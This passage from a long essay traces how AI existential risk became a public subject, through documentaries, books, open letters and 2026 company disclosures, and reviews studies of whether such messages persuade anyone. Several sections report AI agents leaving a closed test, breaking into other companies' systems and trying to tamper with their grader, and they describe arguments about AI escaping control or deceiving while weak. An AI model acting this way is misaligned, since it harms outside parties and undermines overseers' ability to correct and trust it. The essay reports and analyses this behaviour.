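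In *The Immortalist*, a review for *Science*, Shermer (2011) found the portrayal "unmistakably positive" but found the film sad because Kurzweil seemed more intent on reviving his father than on rescuing humanity. Shermer credits Ptolemy with including critics and quotes four of them: Missler, Hurlbut, the physicist Neil Gershenfeld and the writer Kevin Kelly. Gershenfeld says Kurzweil draws conclusions nobody accepts from steps everyone accepts. Kelly thinks the technologies needed to bring back the dead don't exist even in early form. Both doubt Kurzweil's promises, which is different from fearing that they will come true. De Garis, Goertzel and Warwick don't appear in the review.

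Resilience's *Kurzweil* (2011), by an environmentalist writer, faulted Kurzweil for ignoring mineral shortages and the side effects of technology, but it didn't mention machines escaping control either. Reviewers in 2011 watched a scientist in the film predict billions of deaths and treated the prediction as too marginal to discuss. Ptolemy is partly responsible, since he made immortality the film's main subject, but the reviewers' silence also fits Tomasik's account of educated people who had come across the idea of dangerous machines and didn't take it seriously.

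Other viewers thought the film was balanced. *Transcendent Man*, the program note for AFI Fest in Los Angeles, commended Ptolemy for giving critics a voice. In *Transcendent Man*, a recommendation for librarians, Cassady found a wide range of opinion in the film and called it "a bit scary", though he also mentioned its clips of killer robots from B-movies. Dead End Follies even thought the film was highly critical of its subject. How critical it seemed probably depended on which interviews a viewer remembered.

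### How far it traveled

After Tribeca, the film played at festivals in Los Angeles and Amsterdam in November 2009. Its wider release began in February 2011 with a tour of New York, San Jose, Los Angeles, Washington, Boston, London and Toronto, where Kurzweil and Ptolemy answered questions. The film came out on iTunes and video on demand on March 1, and on DVD in May.

The documentary also had good publicity. In the week of the New York screening, Time magazine ran a cover story on the singularity that mentioned the film. Kurzweil promoted it on news channels and on the comedy and talk shows of Stephen Colbert, Jimmy Kimmel and Bill Maher. Anyone who saw only this coverage would have associated the subject with a calm man who expected to live forever.

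These dates and bookings show how Ptolemy and his partners offered the film to the public, but not how many people watched it. On IMDb, about 1,900 users have given it an average of 7.1 out of 10. People who rate a documentary on a film website are a small, self-selected part of its audience, so that number can't be used to estimate how many people saw the film, let alone how many changed their minds. The site's featured review, from April 2011, does show that one viewer understood the film's main message. The reviewer, who was skeptical of Kurzweil at first, repeats the 86% figure as a reason to listen to him and says that his predictions give hope in gloomy times.

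### Later documentaries

Kurzweil kept appearing in films about AI, but he was soon no longer their central figure. *Plug & Pray*, a 2010 German documentary by Jens Schanze, sets him against Joseph Weizenbaum, a former MIT professor who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and later became one of computing's sharpest critics. Weizenbaum had long argued that people shouldn't let computers make decisions that call for human judgment, however well the computers perform. This serious objection applies even to machines that obey perfectly, so it isn't an argument about loss of control.

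Doug Wolens's *The Singularity* (2012) organizes its interviews by topic, with separate sections on the intelligence explosion, thinking machines and conscious machines. Several commentators respond to each topic, and some doubt the timing. This arrangement suits an argument better than a portrait does, because viewers hear different answers to the same question.

Unlike *Transcendent Man*, *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) gives more weight to the dangers of AI than to the benefits. Its director, Chris Paine, who was known for *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, also covers narrower harms such as job loss and autonomous weapons. Kurzweil is one of many interviewees, along with the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, the screenwriter Jonathan Nolan and Elon Musk.

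Musk gives the version of the argument that *Transcendent Man* lacks, that an AI needn't be evil to destroy humanity. If it has a goal and people are in the way, he says, it will remove them as road builders remove an anthill, without any ill will toward ants. This is a better comparison than de Garis's similar one with mosquitoes, because the harm follows from the builders' goal and doesn't require anyone to consider the ants pests. Musk doesn't explain why engineers would give a machine a goal that conflicts with human life, or why they couldn't correct it afterwards, so this later film still leaves out much of the case. But remembering the anthill would help a viewer understand the danger better than remembering the artilect war.

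Musk also warns in the film that an AI dictator, unlike a human one, would never die. He liked the film enough to pay for the public to stream it free during its opening weekend. His support gave the film the backing of a celebrity with a huge online following, but it also tied the message to a man who was running an AI-dependent car company and had helped to found OpenAI, which gave skeptics an easy reason to question his motives.

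*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, returns to a personal story, like that of the son who wants his father back in Kurzweil's film. Roher is expecting a child and wants to know what sort of world the child will live in. He asks both people who fear that AI will end humanity and people who expect it to cure diseases. Focus Features, a Hollywood distributor, released the film in cinemas, a more conventional route to the public than Ptolemy's tour or Musk's free weekend.

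Roher also interviews Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run companies that build the most advanced AI and have both said that it could be catastrophic. *Transcendent Man* had featured a scientist who admitted that his own work might lead to human extinction, but he was an eccentric whom reviewers could leave out of their reviews.

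## How did AI risk become a mainstream subject?

The worry that company heads expressed to Roher in *The AI Doc* had been in print for more than 150 years. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote in a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving faster than people and would end up as their masters. He urged readers, perhaps not quite seriously, to destroy every machine, which put him on the side that de Garis later called Terran.

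The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in the journal *Science* in 1960 that if people give a purpose to a machine they can't stop in time, they had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Two main parts of the case for AI risk were therefore in print by then, but few people read such papers.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a much larger audience in 2000 with an essay in Wired magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He said he became alarmed after a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Kevin Warwick had predicted a machine takeover in a 1997 book, but one reviewer wondered how seriously he meant it. Joy was harder to dismiss because he had helped build the industry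 he was warning about.

### A philosopher's book and three famous names

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, is a dry, careful book. It explains the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence at length, and adds that a machine might behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong. The book ranked 17th on the New York Times list of science bestsellers that August, a respectable result for a philosopher but not a sign of wide fame.

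Warnings from famous people brought AI risk to a wider audience. In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and in January 2015 Bill Gates wrote on Reddit that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned.

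Hawking, Gates and Musk left out most of Bostrom's reasoning when they warned the public about AI. Hawking kept part of Good's argument, that a machine could redesign itself ever faster while humans evolve slowly. Gates said machines would first do many jobs for us and become a worry a few decades later, but he didn't explain how. Musk distorted the argument by comparing AI to a demon, which brought back the evil machine that Bostrom had carefully removed. None of the three was an AI researcher, so AI researchers could dismiss them. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he worried about killer robots about as much as he worried about overpopulation on Mars.

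Tim Urban's long account on Wait But Why, published that winter, put much of the reasoning back. He explained Bostrom's pessimism and Kurzweil's optimism, and cited a 2013 survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. The median expert in the survey thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 52% chance that its effects would be good or extremely good and a 31% chance that they would be bad or extremely bad.

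Urban's most memorable image suggests faster progress than his evidence supports. He draws intelligence as a staircase, with chimps a step below humans, and imagines a machine two steps above us that might need only hours to climb each further step. He asks readers to expect such a machine very shortly after the first one reaches human level. But the median expert in the survey gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. Urban reports both figures further down the page.

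### ChatGPT and two letters

Urban thought people would find AI hard to believe in until they saw it do something. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people were using it by January. ChatGPT weakened one common reason for ignoring AI risk, the belief that capable AI was science fiction, although its ability to write a passable school essay wasn't evidence that AI would kill anyone.

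The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published its pause letter in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. No leading laboratory paused. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks the idea made little sense then, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

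In May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the danger. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by its launch, including Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

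The sentence answered dismissals like Ng's with the names of eminent people who feared extinction. It contained no argument, so people who disagreed about the argument could sign it. Diplomats still took notice. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the risks of AI that year, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, and China's representative warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse".

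In 2024, The Hill reported, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone but their employers. Six of them withheld their names.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalls that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, after which attention declined. He thinks some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. In his view, they sounded religious or borrowed from science fiction, and they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks a backlash was inevitable. Amodei isn't neutral, because he runs a company that those people wanted to stop, but his complaint resembles Tomasik's about the word "Singularity".

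### A blunt book and a call for prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had no interest in sounding moderate. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Tomasik was once embarrassed to mention. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) reached the New York Times bestseller list for general nonfiction, a broader category than the science list, where Bostrom's book had ranked 17th.

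*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restates the full argument for readers without any background. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, rather than by writing its goals, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals it has. Evolution "trained" humans to seek energy-rich food in much the same way, and humans later invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to develop similarly strange preferences, have no use for humans in satisfying them, and win any conflict with us. They want governments to agree on a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

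The book's title simplifies its claim, which is that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and present understanding. Someone who accepts the whole book could therefore still favor building superintelligence once researchers know how to do so safely.

A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signers and called them a bipartisan coalition. They included Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

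### The builders ask for a way to slow down

At the start of 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that his biggest surprise of the previous three years was the "lack of public recognition" of how close very powerful AI was. He found it "absolutely wild" that people were still arguing about the same old political issues.

The AI companies' own disclosures then did much to make AI risk a mainstream subject. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates the change to three announcements. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. On June 4, the company reported that its AI was writing over 80% of its code and called for a coordinated way to pause. That announcement got a mixed reception, as the Scientific American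 headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* indicates. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had left a closed test and broken into other companies' systems.

A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing development. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

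The employees who signed the open letter asked for a way to slow AI development but left open when to use it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the drafters were very skilled. They separated preparing to intervene from intervening, replaced "pause" with the gentler "pace", and left out the full scale of the danger. Mowshowitz would have been more explicit about extinction, but he thinks the letter is about as explicit as it could be while still attracting those signatories. It was the largest public warning that employees of AI companies had ever given. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI, one of the companies they were warning about, had helped shape the letter's language.

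In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and declared that the "people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade, Anderson Morris reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. Joe Benton, who had also left an Anthropic safety team, published his reasons for leaving that Friday. He wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The Associated Press covered both departures alongside the next day's events in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), carried in Broadband Breakfast.

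On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has begun to help build its successors, and progress has sped up sharply since the summer. The second is that OpenAI's agents behaved in July like a "fanatically devoted collective". He proposes that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democracies then try to reach terms with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators.

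In Argentina, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compared Amodei's essay with Coxon's resignation and found the same diagnosis in both, point by point. The two men differ in their response, as Coxon left, whereas Amodei promised to let others watch Anthropic's work and made slowing down depend on his competitors. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay within hours.

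Eleven days later, Altman and Amodei briefed the representatives of fifteen governments at the UN Security Council. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei as saying that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarized their message for a general audience as a warning about humans losing control of AI and AI getting into the wrong hands.

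### Incidents as publicity

Earlier warnings about AI had described hypothetical events, but by 2026 there were real incidents with dates and named victims. OpenAI's agents had reached real companies without permission, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had done the same in less serious cases. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

The incidents persuaded some people whom arguments hadn't. Altman, long in favor of moving fast, said the July break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On September 3, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called the agents' behavior a "warning shot" and worried about models "going rogue" in the digital systems that society depends on (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

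Clément Delangue and Amodei, however, drew nearly opposite lessons from the break-in. Delangue, who co-founded the AI company Hugging Face, one of the victims, told the Security Council that AI had attacked his company and that the company had also defended itself with AI. It used a Chinese model for its defense because comparable American ones had tighter restrictions. He concluded that the world needs more freely available AI. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved equally badly but were more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

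That forecast is alarming but falls far short of extinction. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as AI improves, but the July incident is direct evidence only of the first stage of that progression, in which agents do harmful things nobody asked for. People still disagree about whether later systems could escape correction altogether.

### Counting signatures

Open letters leave a record of numbers, though the numbers measure different things.

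| Statement | Who signed | What they asked for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Anyone who wished to | A six-month halt to training the most powerful systems | Over 30,000 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI scientists and other notable figures | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Over 350 at launch |
| Insiders' letter, 2024 | Current and former AI company employees | Freedom to criticize their companies | 13 |
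| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Anyone who wished to | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Over 50,000 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of leading AI companies | Tools for slowing down | 1,134 on the first day, later 1,324 |

Fifty thousand people is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and a member of the public risks nothing by signing a web page. The employees' signatures are more informative, because they know the technology and depend on the industry for their living. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from launch day, includes 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded a total of 1,324.

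Nearly a quarter of the signers of the 2026 statement withheld their names, compared with almost half in 2024. The 2024 group accused its employers of silencing people, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly welcomed the 2026 statement, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Employees run less risk when they agree with their employers, so the drop in anonymity does not show that speaking up had become safer in general.

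Observers have also dated the breakthrough very differently. Tomasik thought it had come by early 2015. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that safety concerns went mainstream with Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Both can be right, since the subject reached newspaper readers in 2015 but people in the industry began to discuss it routinely only much later. By November 2026 even hostile critics were treating it as a serious issue. The philosopher Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL for a group of movements that they blame for the pursuit of superintelligence. Torres has long attacked people on both sides of the AI risk debate, yet Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, lists "the out-of-control AI race" among a few urgent problems, next to the climate crisis and a war.

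### What survived the retelling

Of the arguments for AI risk, Good's intelligence explosion has spread most widely. Hawking used part of it, Urban drew it as a staircase, and the employees' 2026 statement was based entirely on it. The argument is short and can be understood without any philosophy. People making it can now also cite figures, because companies have begun reporting how much of their code and research AI does.

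The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence have had little success outside books. The employees warned of systems that people can't control but didn't explain why such systems would do anything terrible. Amodei also mostly skips the theory and points to what the agents did. This is persuasive, and the July incident fits the theory. Agents that were only trying to pass a test broke into systems unrelated to their task and tried to tamper with the program grading them, because access to other systems and influence over the grader could help them pass.

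According to Amodei, some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Although Bostrom lists self-preservation as an intermediate aim, this behavior fits his argument because he treats survival only as a means to other goals. It fits poorly with the popular picture of a machine that wants to live.

Press coverage was least accurate about conditions and qualifications. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported in Fortune that the employees wanted tools for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary", but the headline described a "slowdown plan". Amodei wrote of a future swarm with "greater" capabilities, but *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an otherwise careful opinion piece in The New Indian Express, changed this to "a little more capability". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning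 About The Race They Started* described the July incident as the misbehavior of an agent in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face. No such project existed, and readers of the article would not have learned the most important fact about the case, which is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Are the warnings marketing?

When a company warns that its product might end the world, many people assume it is selling something. David Sacks, an investor who became the White House's AI adviser, has pressed this charge hardest. In May 2025 he accused Anthropic of taking legitimate concerns and publicizing the most sensational version of them. That October he called this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic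 Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring and partisan account, reports both remarks, but even there Sacks allows that AI escaping control is a legitimate worry. He disputes how likely and how near it is.

The two accusations predict different behavior. If the warnings are advertising, we should expect companies to exaggerate how powerful their systems are. Anthropic's April announcement fits that fairly well, because a model that finds flaws everyone else missed sounds worth paying for. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". The timing also looks bad. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published his September essay, and by December it had done so at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece.

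Advertising explains the summer's admissions less well. A company that admits its agents broke into other businesses is telling customers that it can't control what it sells, and it risks lawsuits and investigations. Advertising also doesn't explain Coxon and Benton, who attacked the industry as they left it, or Bostrom and Wiener, who had no AI company to promote.

The second accusation, that the companies want favorable rules, is more serious. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly requirements would crush newcomers while rich companies absorbed the expense. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. METR, the research organization that Amodei names as an example, says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that part of METR's funding came from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to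 its president. Anthropic has also agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a financial reason to be lenient.

Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answered him with the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. By that theory, business leaders would seek rules that bankrupt others.

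His theory applies more strongly to some parts of Amodei's plan than to others. Its second step would have leading companies agree to limit how fast they improve their products, with a government waiver from antitrust law. Competitors who do that are behaving like a cartel, whatever their reasons, and they would gain from it even if the danger were imaginary. A cartel would have less reason to want inspectors inside the largest companies. As Infobae describes the promise, the inspectors could publish unfavorable findings, and Anthropic could remove only sensitive information.

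Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, but says it has tried to put caution ahead of speed. Others defend his sincerity. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha sees someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Sincerity is hard to check from outside, but an action that costs money is better evidence of it than good writing. In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The delay has a real but small cost for a company racing its competitors, and outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for the reason.

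None of this settles whether AI is dangerous. A company with an interest in a warning may still be right, as a fire-alarm company may be about fires. Bengio, who runs no AI company, told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he also said citizens and governments shouldn't accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because the companies had chosen to race. Someone who shares his view can take Amodei's warning seriously and still insist that a government choose and pay the inspectors.

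## Do arguments, books and films change what people think about AI risk?

To find out whether a message changed people's minds, researchers need to know what the same people would have thought without it. The most reliable way is to divide people into groups at random, show each group something different and then ask everyone the same questions. The groups should start out alike, so the message is the most likely cause of any large difference afterwards. Bestseller lists and signature counts lack this comparison, so they show only that a message reached people or that people already agreed with it.

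### Headlines about extinction

The largest test of this kind examined a common complaint about AI risk, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items from real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so they differed in subject but not in tone.

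The extinction headlines slightly raised participants' ratings of how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale it rose by 0.31, but that increase could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

Concern about present harms didn't reliably fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after the same correction. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

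This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people forget another. It doesn't settle the complaint about distraction, which is partly about limited space on front pages and limited time in legislatures. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading any bad news about AI. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of present harms by 0.18 points. Hoes and Gilardi report no later interviews, so how long the change lasted is unknown.

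### Arguments and messages

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a study by the research group AI Impacts, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments for AI being dangerous, and then estimated the chance again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

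Even that small rise is hard to interpret. One of the eleven "arguments" was a decoy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It did poorly at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant called an argument fairly compelling but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts describes the survey as small and scrappy, and much of the change in estimates may be noise.

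The result was clearer in the first round, where each argument was followed by counterarguments and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, the overall shift was upward. Forty people are too few to establish much, but public arguments about AI nearly always meet a reply, so tests of one-sided messages probably overstate how persuasive those messages would be in public.

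The argument from expert opinion did worst, although the movement has relied heavily on the signatures of eminent people. A reader of the survey suggested that the argument may have reassured participants, because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while the participants' own average was already 24%. The extinction statement of 2023 made a similar appeal to authority but gave no number, and might have done better. The most successful arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control. Arguments about a hostile or rival new kind of agent, which are closer to Bostrom's, did less well.

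Experts may be no easier to persuade. Field randomly assigned each of the 111 specialists in the 2025 survey to read one of four texts, which were a passage by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a neutral Wired article that mentioned no existential risk. The changes in their views were small and inconclusive. With fewer than 30 people per text, the survey could have detected only a very large effect.

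Some studies report far more persuasion, largely because of how they measured it. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, spend about three minutes on a survey that included one of four readings. Afterwards, 79% said it had made them more concerned. But Wilson had no baseline measurement or control group, and the survey offered three answers for greater concern and only one for less. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. AI Impacts instead asked participants for a number twice and calculated the change, and only a fifth gave a higher number the second time.

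*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people act. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last among most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

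The result is a ranking, so it doesn't show whether any of the messages, from first to last, changes people's minds. Each theme also had only three messages, and one badly received sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Several of the researchers work for organizations that want the public to mobilize on AI, and they recommend using messages about jobs and children to build demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They didn't test whether people who are angry about jobs go on to support such rules.

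They explain the poor performance of messages about existential risk by saying that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and have no experience of anything like an AI takeover. The first reason seems the weakest, because messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death, and they beat messages about inequality and mental health. In focus groups, people talking about children kept bringing up real teenagers who had killed themselves. The respondents seem to have been willing to think about death when they could picture how it would happen.

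An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia had a similar result. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues wrote pairs of stories about harms such as deepfakes and chemical weapons, with one version following a single victim and the other giving statistics. Every story raised concern, but the single-victim versions raised it by only 0.06 points more. Readers found an invented story about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent the most compelling. This approach is harder for people who warn of extinction, because they have no real victim to describe yet.

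### Who is in the audience

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median audience member afterwards thought there was a 70% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who weren't told to make that assumption, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

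The audience had also answered the question on the way in, and the median was already 50%, so those two numbers don't show that Soares was extraordinarily persuasive. Like de Garis's lecture audiences, these people had chosen to come.

The problem, which researchers call self-selection, can produce a large difference between viewers and non-viewers even when a film or talk has had no effect. Suppose 300 of a town's 1,000 adults worry about AI. Ninety of them go to see a documentary on the subject, as do 35 of the other adults, and nobody changes their mind. Afterwards, 90 of the 125 viewers (72%) are worried, compared with 210 of the 875 non-viewers (24%). The 48-point gap exists only because worried people were more likely to see the film.

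Now suppose the film does persuade ten of the 35. The pollster finds that 100 of the 125 viewers, or 80%, are worried, and reports a gap of 56 points. But the film raised the share of its audience who were worried by 8 points, which the pollster would have found by questioning the same viewers before and after the film.

Kestin and Soares collected estimates of AI risk before and after the talk from 89 of about 180 people present. The median rose 20 points, partly because respondents chose among broad ranges, while the mean rose only about 6, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 didn't change their answer. The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Among 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, possibly because they gave more weight to Kestin's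 counterarguments.

This is some evidence against the view of Trippenbach and colleagues that such a blunt message will make most people defensive, but it comes only from people who chose to attend. People who have just listened to an author for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The before-and-after survey had no comparison group from a talk on another subject. The speaker was one of the two people who reported the result, and they did not survey the audience again after that evening.

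Before-and-after studies of news items can show even larger changes in opinion. *AI X-risk in the News* found that concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people saw an item from The Economist. Hoes and Gilardi, who used a control group, found changes of a fraction of a point. The two studies asked different questions about different material, but the gap is wide enough to be a reason for caution about results without a control group.

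Randomized experiments also have a weakness, because researchers pay people to read things they would normally skip. People who choose a book or film themselves might be easier to persuade, or might already agree with it.

### What two disaster films did

Nobody took such measurements for *Transcendent Man*, but researchers did for two films about other catastrophes. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) describe two large randomized experiments on political messages. People readily believed what they saw on video, but video was barely better than text at persuading them.

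In the Hollywood film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on an ice age within days. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, immediately before and after they watched the film. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, which suggests that the film made people more uneasy about the planet in general.

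But viewers' estimate of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Of these viewers, 83% could say that fresh water flowing into the Atlantic caused the film's disaster, but only 30% mentioned greenhouse gases. Researchers at Cambridge also surveyed filmgoers, some before the film and others after it. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), those who had seen it were more willing to spend an imaginary $1,000 on reducing emissions but less likely to understand the science.

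In each of three studies with very different material, roughly three people in five gave the same answer before and after.

| Study | What people read or saw | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | One short argument | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion of about an hour | 33% | 61% | 7% |
| Lowe and colleagues | A disaster film | 26% | 61% | 12% |

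The scales differ, so the table can't show which was most effective. Some people also started at the top of a scale, so their scores couldn't rise.

After the film, about 44% of the Norwich viewers said they would do more than they already did for the climate, but under 3% said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government, the actions most directly relevant to politics. A month later, Lowe and colleagues could get only 11 of them back for discussion groups. Some were recycling more, but one said that "the feelings fade" as daily life resumes. Another said the film had affected them no more than other films did, and mentioned spending a month after the zombie film *28 Days Later* wondering how to survive, which suggests that people can think about a fictional danger for weeks without believing in it.

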